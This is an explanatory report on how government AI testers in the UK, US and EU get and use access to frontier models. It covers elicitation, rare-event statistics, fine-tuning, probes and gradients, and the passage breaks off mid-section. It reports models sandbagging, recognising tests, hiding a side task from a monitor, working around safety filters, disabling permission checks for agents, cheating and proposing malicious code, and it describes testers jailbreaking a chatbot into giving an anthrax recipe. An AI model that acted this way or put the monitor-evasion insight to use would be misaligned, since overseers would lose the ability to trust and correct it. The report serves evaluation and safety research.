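# Government testing of frontier AI models: what access evaluators need and whether they can share it

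## Who tests AI models for governments, and what does access mean?

Several governments now run bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangers to national security and public safety. The practice began in 2023. Testers usually get access shortly before a model's release, and usually because the developer has agreed to it. The leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are private companies that keep their models on servers they control, so what a government can find out depends heavily on what a company lets testers do and for how long.

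### The testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the largest and best funded government bodies that test AI models. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, trace it to a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit.

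The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that the institute has no regulatory power. Its researchers report their findings to the company that made the model, which decides what to fix.

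The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". President Trump signed that order on 29 September, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

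The current mandate is almost word for word the one from June 2025. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and checking foreign models for backdoors. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is an odd task for a testing laboratory, and it may affect how the centre treats a foreign tester who asks for help.

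The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

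The European Union's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, which created it in January 2024. It enforces the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts these among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

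The staff is small for that job. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave figures of over 140 people in the whole office and over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit slightly lower. That unit and the one for regulation and compliance now have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Unlike the British institute, which has the technical staff but no power to compel anyone, the AI Office has that power but only roughly 40 people to use it on the most advanced models.

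Other governments have set up their own bodies. Japan's dates from early 2024, and Singapore gave the work to its Digital Trust Centre. Canada and India followed in a second wave. South Korea, which also has an institute, hosted the May 2024 summit where governments launched an international network of these bodies. Australia opened a centre in 2026. The New York Times lists France and China as having such bodies too. Kore and Dhawan write that most institutes of this type lack regulatory power, though this varies by country.

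### What they test for

Government testers all give high priority to cyberattacks. They test how much a model can help someone break into a computer network, and whether it can break in alone. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested models on a 32-step corporate network attack that takes a skilled human about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Testers also check whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The American mandate gives only these three examples of "demonstrable risks". The EU's rules add radiological and nuclear threats and risks to fundamental rights.

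UK AISI and the AI Office also work on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. UK AISI studies whether models can do AI research on their own, copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. It also studies whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them, which would cast doubt on all other test results. In November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, although they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

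Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards, which are the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the filters around it, and the monitoring of users. A New York Times reporter watched four UK AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused at first, but they then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

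Testers need different versions of a model to test its dangerous abilities and its safeguards. A refusal hides what the model can do, so a tester checking whether it could help with a weapon needs a version that answers. To check whether a member of the public could get that help, the tester needs the model with the same safeguards that customers will encounter. If the model runs on a company's own servers, the tester normally has to ask the company for the version without refusal training (a "helpful-only" model).

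### How a language model produces an answer

A language model turns the tokens of a prompt, which are words or pieces of words, into lists of numbers and passes these through a long series of layers. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with the **weights**, which are numbers fixed by training, and sends the results to the next layer. These intermediate results, called **activations**, change with every prompt, while the billions of weights stay the same. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file containing them and enough computers can run it.

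At the end of the last layer each token in the vocabulary has a score, $z_i$. A standard formula turns the scores into **token probabilities**:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software normally picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

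An ordinary user sees only the tokens drawn. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000 when someone asks for a dangerous recipe. A tester who asks ten times has a 99 percent chance of seeing ten refusals, and might conclude that the model always refuses. A tester who can read the probabilities sees the remaining 0.1 percent on the first try. (An attacker with an automated script doesn't need to see it. A few thousand attempts will do.)

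Training relies on **gradients**. The developer defines a loss $L$, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes when a weight $w$ changes slightly, and each training step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. **Fine-tuning** continues this training on a finished model, with data chosen for a purpose, such as examples of answering requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Testers can also compute gradients with respect to the prompt instead of the weights. This shows them which wording changes are likely to raise the chance of a forbidden answer the most, so they need far less guesswork.

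Two other kinds of software around the model can distort a test. **Filters** are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. A tester who gets a refusal from the public product may not know whether the model or a filter produced it. A **scaffold** gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can carry out a long task instead of answering one question. A poorly designed scaffold can make a capable model look weak.

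### What access consists of

The usual terms for levels of access come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI. With black-box access, a tester writes inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access also gives the tester limited information about the model's internals, such as token probabilities. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it.

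The borders blur in practice. Some developers offer fine-tuning through an interface: the customer uploads data and gets the use of a changed model, but sees nothing of its insides. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box, but this form of it is closer to grey. With that one change, their matching of techniques to access looks like this:

| What the tester can do | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box on the developer's servers | White-box with a copy of the weights |
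|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions; attack by hand or with automated prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guide attacks by token probabilities | No | Yes, if the developer shows them | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune | No | Sometimes, through an interface | Yes | Yes |
| Guide attacks by gradients; study activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the weights | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row distinguishes having a copy of a model from having permission to run operations on it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, under which a tester can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights. This restriction limits the tester very little technically, but it matters a lot to the developer, which cannot reliably take back a copy. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train its refusals away, keep it after an agreement has ended,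 or have it stolen. The developer can make permission to run operations as narrow as it likes and end it by closing the account. However, a government's tests then run on the computers of the company it is testing, which is a problem if the test questions are secret.

None of this arises with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In 2026 the American centre assessed one of these, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government can therefore study abilities close to the frontier in full detail without any company's cooperation, but only some months after closed models reach them. It cannot study the newest closed models this way, or the safeguards their developers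 put around them.

Testers need information about a model as well as the model itself. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data and methods, documentation, deployment plans and the results of the company's own tests. This information helps testers decide where to look and avoid some basic mistakes. For example, if the questions in a test were already in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization rather than ability. It is unclear how much of this information UK AISI gets. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained, while the institute speaks of "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies explain their general approach but withhold the details.

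The last part of access is time. UK AISI's attackers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT model. A team with four hours might have reported that the safeguards held. Tests of dangerous abilities can take much longer because testers have to build a scaffold, repeat long tasks and try various ways of getting the model to show its full ability, work that specialists call elicitation. Three days of white-box access could easily be less useful than two months of black-box access. Some researchers grade access on a scale from AL1 to AL3, and what a government wants to establish with its access also matters a good deal.

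How much access do testers need to support a particular claim, such as that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon, or that its filters will hold against a determined attacker? And can one government's testers share that access with another's? A tester with an account can share only what the developer's server permits, but a tester with a copy of the weights could pass it on even if the contract forbade it, which gives a company a strong reason not to hand one over.

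## What can testers learn by querying a model?

A tester with black-box access learns about a model only from what it writes and does. That can be enough to prove that the model has a dangerous ability, because anyone can check, for example, whether its attack on a practice network worked. Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder, because the tester may have failed to bring it out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this a false negative in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Most of the extra permissions a tester can request within black-box access help avoid false negatives.

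### A capability test from start to finish

UK AISI has published how it tests models' hacking ability. Testers first work out how a model could contribute to real harm, then choose tasks that represent steps toward that harm. For hacking, UK AISI has a private set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff design the experiments and draft the report before they get the model, because they have little time to test it before release.

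Testers then connect the model to a scaffold. UK AISI often uses a simple one called ReAct, which runs the model in a loop. The model writes down its next step, calls a tool such as a command line, and reads the output before choosing another step. This repeats until the model submits a correct answer or uses up its token budget. Testers also try out prompts and settings on separate practice tasks, because tuning them on the real questions would inflate the score.

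A model's output is partly random, so UK AISI repeats each task, typically five or ten times, and averages the results. The chance of at least one success also matters, because an attacker who can see which break-in attempt worked can ignore the failures. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

Hacking tests are easy to score, since software can check whether the model found the hidden text. On the 32-step network attack, testers count the steps completed to see how close a model came. Biology and chemistry tests are harder to score because the useful answers are open-ended. Experts write a marking scheme, a second language model applies it, and testers calibrate that model against marks from human experts. UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It also has experts question the model freely,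 and runs studies that compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. Those studies probably come closest to what a government wants to know, but they take too long to run in every field.

### Why a low score can mislead

A pass rate alone doesn't explain why a model failed. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 transcripts of agents, built on nine models, attempting the 71 hacking tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several gave up on hard tasks and declared them unsolvable, and two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one every turn. None of these failures shows that a model can't hack. The American centre at NIST also reviews transcripts, and contributed to a paper with UK AISI on how to do it.

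Testers' own mistakes can matter even more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an audit of cybersecurity tests, including one on which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The test allowed five tokens per answer, but the hosting service rejected requests for fewer than 16, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers. After the auditors raised the limit to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

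The same kind of failure can make a model look good in safety tests. Singapore AISI (2026) pointed out that an agent that fails at its task may seem safe only because it never gets far enough to leak anything. Testers therefore have to score ability and safety separately.

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a check for this in Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. A grader model read 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cyber tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The audit, which Anthropic calls lightweight, would probably catch a model that openly reasoned about failing, but might well miss one that made plausible mistakes without revealing its intent. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1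 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

A tester can conclude that a model is unable to do something only after ruling out all other explanations for its failure. Careful reading and repeated attempts deal with refusals and bugs fairly well, but sandbagging is much harder to rule out from the outside.

### How much the set-up changes a score

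Weak elicitation is the explanation that researchers have measured best. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested how much scores rise when a model can do more computing on each task. They gave five public tests to six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all using the same simple scaffold. They raised the token limits, replaced the older parts of long runs with summaries so that the model could keep going, and allowed up to 999 answers per run. They ran each task ten times, and in five of those runs they told the model whether its answers were right.

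| Test | Usual token limit | Raised token limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

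The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. Gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual limits are already generous. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but from a starting limit of 1 million tokens.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. The effect of feedback matters for judging danger because a hacker finds out immediately whether a break-in worked, while someone trying to make a pathogen may not.

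The effect is large in hacking tests. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled human about two hours. UK AISI estimates that with 50 million tokens, they would have the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. The longest task in UK AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve and its exact value is uncertain. There is good evidence, though, that models do better with more tokens. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

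More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from a much larger computing budget on Cybench, a hacking test. Testers can't know this in advance, so they have to keep raising the limit until the score stops rising. Prompts, tools and scaffolds also affect scores. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

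### What extra permissions add

Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 because refusals would have counted as wrong answers. UK AISI considers it essential to have both this version and the public one, and to be able to switch safeguards on and off.

Filters can also distort a score by changing which model answers. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, a less capable model may take over the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over after cyber-related blocks. A tester who asked the filtered product about hacking could therefore get a score that partly reflects the older model's abilities. By switching filters off one at a time, testers can also learn which filter stops an attack and whether anything else would stop it if that filter failed.

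Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but testers can't always read it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. The rate was 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on and zero for GPT-5. The testers could read Claude's reasoning but not GPT-5's, so the zero is only weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't suspect a test.

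Anthropic has a rough measure of how much it helps to see a model's reasoning. It told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a second model that was monitoring it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 25% of runs when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, and in 16–17% when the monitor could. Access to reasoning helps, but a capable model can still hide things from a reader who has it.

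Testers can start looking for a model's weak spots sooner if they have access to earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Souly and colleagues used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 to find topics that provoked unusual behaviour, and built their test scenarios around them. Testers who see only the final version have to find the weak spots and measure them in the same short period. But a checkpoint is a poor substitute for the final model. UK AISI received two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, so testers who saw only the older one would have underestimated the model's ability.

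A tester who can't give a model tools and long runs learns what it knows about hacking but not whether it can carry out an attack. Giving a model tools and long runs is also risky. During one test at the AI Security Institute, an agent proposed a malicious code change to a real public software project. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

### Rare behaviour and rate limits

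Some failures are so rare that the number of runs decides whether a tester sees them. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 300 runs give

$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$$

So about 74% of the time, the tester sees nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the tester needs

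$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The number of runs testers need for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once is roughly three divided by its probability per run. Testers who see no misbehavior in 300 runs can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100. If customers started a million runs a day, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs would do so about 1,000 times a day.

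Real rates can be lower still. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or starting other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Even at 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this behavior at least once.

If each run takes two hours and the developer allows ten at once, 2,995 runs take 25 days, too long for a test window of a week or two. With 100 at once, they take two and a half days. Money is a smaller obstacle, since UK AISI's long hacking runs averaged about $10 each, or about $30,000 for the whole set. For this kind of question, raising the rate limit tenfold allows as many extra runs as making the window ten times longer.

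Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by choosing situations in which the behaviour is more likely. If a well-chosen scenario raises the rate to 1 in 50, 149 runs are enough. But more runs won't help if the behaviour depends on a trigger that nobody tries, or if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

By 2025, models' ability to recognise tests was already affecting published results. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes, because its outputs often stated that it was in a test. Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment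 in 2026 because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but models may still recognise them as tests. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and compared the results with records of their own staff's real use. On ordinary tasks, the best model told the two apart 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, models still recognised the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. None of the four models sabotaged anything, but the researchers acknowledge that a model might do so only when it was confident it would not be caught.

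Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour. The effects may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic got these figures by examining the models' internal data, which a black-box tester can't do. cheema objects that Anthropic barely explains how the behaviour changed.

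One outside experiment has measured that change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single scenario and took a couple of days, but it suggests that a test the model recognises could make Fable 5.2 look much more honest than it is.

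Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, so testers can't simply assume the opposite and adjust for it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot. Correct and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's capability score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model identified a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

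*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for measuring how easily models recognise a particular test, which could help testers replace the tests that models spot most easily. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is more direct, but it requires records of real use, which an outside tester would have to get from the developer.

### When querying is enough

Like black-box testers, most people who might misuse a closed model can only query it. If testers with a good scaffold and a large budget can't get an unfiltered, helpful-only version to complete an attack, someone with an ordinary account is unlikely to manage it with the same model soon. Black-box tests suit safeguards particularly well, since the tester is in the same position as the attacker. When a test reveals a dangerous ability, a government can usually act on the result without studying the model's internals.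 Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information may be suitable for minor updates and for models that pose little systemic risk.

This argument holds only if attackers can do no more than query the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, and a thief who stole the weights could train the model on anything. Testers can get a fair idea of what a stolen model could do before further training by querying a helpful-only version, but not of what it could do after training on, for example, weapons data.

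Elicitation also improves after a test ends. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford the larger budget. If the model runs on the developer's servers, testers can repeat the test with better tools and the developer can tighten the safeguards, but this isn't possible for a stolen copy.

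## What do fine-tuning, internal data and weights add?

A tester has to train a model to find out what it could do after further training. Reading the signals inside a model also requires more than the ability to send it prompts. Casper and colleagues made the case for deeper access in 2024, when, as far as anyone knew, outside audits of the leading models relied on querying. They compared auditing by querying to judging software without reading or changing its code. Google, by contrast, had asserted in 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

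The 2024 paper showed that deeper access gives testers more techniques, but it didn't measure how much more they would find. Later experiments have measured some of this, mostly on models that anyone can download. Most outside evaluators still work by querying models, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### Token probabilities

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model will answer a dangerous request with one particular four-token sentence. The tester sends the request with that sentence attached and reads the probability of each token, given everything before it. If the four probabilities are 0.001, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole sentence is their product:

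$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.0002$$

A tester who can see the model's probabilities learns from a single pass that it gives this answer once in 5,000 attempts. A tester without them has to sample answers and count. In 1,000 samples, there is an 82% chance of seeing none, and the tester would then estimate a rate of zero. If exactly one turns up, the estimate is 1 in 1,000, which is five times too high. An estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 500,000 samples.

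This works only if the interface can score text that the tester supplies. An interface that lists only the few most likely tokens may omit the dangerous one. The result is the probability of one exact wording, so the total rate of harmful answers could be higher. When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning, so the tester still has to sample many chains of reasoning.

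Anthropic researchers have used these probabilities to forecast failures that a small test would miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability $p$ that each prompt would produce a harmful answer. They converted each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and found that among the most dangerous prompts the share $S$ with a score above $\psi$ follows a simple pattern:

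$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended the line. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they set $S = 1/n$ and solved for $\psi$. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. These forecasts are rough, but without this method, a test of 900 prompts in which nothing went wrong would give no forecast. The method assumes that customers' prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers have good reason to write prompts that don't.

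Token probabilities help less when a behavior is rare because the prompts that trigger it are rare. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion using the activations in the model's final layer, which requires white-box access.

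### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't show when asked. The best measurements of this effect come from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

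They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that searched for effective prompts and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. The test used multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and guessing gets about 25% right. The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
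|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester with only prompts would have scored the rerouted model at 28%, barely better than guessing, and might have cleared it. Fine-tuning was the most effective tampering attack. It used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight unlearning methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The training probably revived knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed, because so few examples can't teach much biology and the recovered scores stop near the original 70%. The one method that held up, tamper attack resistance, had badly damaged the model's general ability.

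These results also matter for closed models whose customers can only write prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. UK AISI then ran a private prompt attack that most of the research team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve, though the five exceptions show that this estimate can be too low.

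A fine-tuning interface is enough for this, provided the developer doesn't screen out the dangerous examples. Charnock and colleagues therefore specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning and think developers could offer it now.

### Detecting sandbagging

Sandbagging is harder to study than unlearning, which developers do deliberately, because researchers have no frontier models known to sandbag. They use substitutes called password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. By including the password, researchers can measure the abilities that the model doesn't show without it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) uses such models to compare elicitation techniques. Charnock and colleagues cite that paper and the unlearning experiments as evidence that white-box methods can uncover dangerous abilities that querying misses entirely.

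*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest UK AISI ran to test whether sandbagging can be detected. One team prepared five models, including two made to perform below their ability on some tests. The other team had to identify those two. In its first 160 hours of staff time, it could read transcripts, vary prompts and study activations, but not train the models, and it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get on average.

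The forms of access differed a lot in how much they helped:

| What the team used | Result |
|---|---|
| Transcripts and prompts | Missed a model that had learned to imitate a weaker one; made all three honest models look suspicious |
| Activations | Pointed to sandbagging in one model across many tests, but harmless quirks such as double negatives also set off the detector |
| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but sometimes raised honest models' scores too |
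| Training on other tests, or training against refusals | Did not reliably expose sandbagging |

The team ran out of time to train on every test. Later analysis suggested that it would probably have caught the second sandbagging model if it had done so.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a government that wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack. If a score rises after one worked example, the higher score is the better estimate of the danger, whether the model had been hiding its ability or hadn't understood the task.

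Worked examples could be hard to get, though. UK AISI's team took its examples from a stronger model. Testers of the world's most capable model have no stronger one to use, so experts would have to write the answers, including correct answers to questions about weapons.

### Activations

Testers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the numbers inside the model. They record activations while the model gives answers that they know to be honest or dishonest. The simplest kind of probe learns a list of weights $v$ and a constant $c$, and turns new activations $h$ into an estimated probability of dishonesty:

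$$P(\text{dishonest}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + c)}}$$

Activations can help testers detect lies more accurately, and with fewer labelled conversations, than the text alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compared lie detectors on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. It scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given 3,000 labelled conversations but no activations scored 0.90. With activations from one layer, detectors scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

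The detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the researchers tested them on new kinds of lie. The researchers had trained the detectors on models instructed to deceive, and the new cases included a model denying that it knew something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On one kind of lie, the score fell to about 0.5 for two models. In those cases, the detectors did best with token probabilities and got worse as the researchers added activations. The researchers suggest that the extra detail led the detectors to learn features specific to one type of lie.

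This is a serious problem for safety testing, because testers would want a probe to detect lies that nobody has labelled yet. It also fits UK AISI's experience with double negatives. Testers have good reason to look more closely when a probe fires, but they learn little from its not firing if the kind of deception they are looking for was absent from its training.

Probes may do better on behaviour that testers can label reliably. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score). Its probes detect that signal while a model is working.

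Evaluators can answer some questions without activations. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, activations barely helped because the outputs already contained the answer, and making more queries helped more.

### Gradients and custom training objectives

Gradients speed up the search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. If the tester replaces one token with another, the gradient gives a quick estimate of the change in the loss $L$, which is low when the model is likely to give the forbidden answer. With $e$ for the list of numbers that represents a token:

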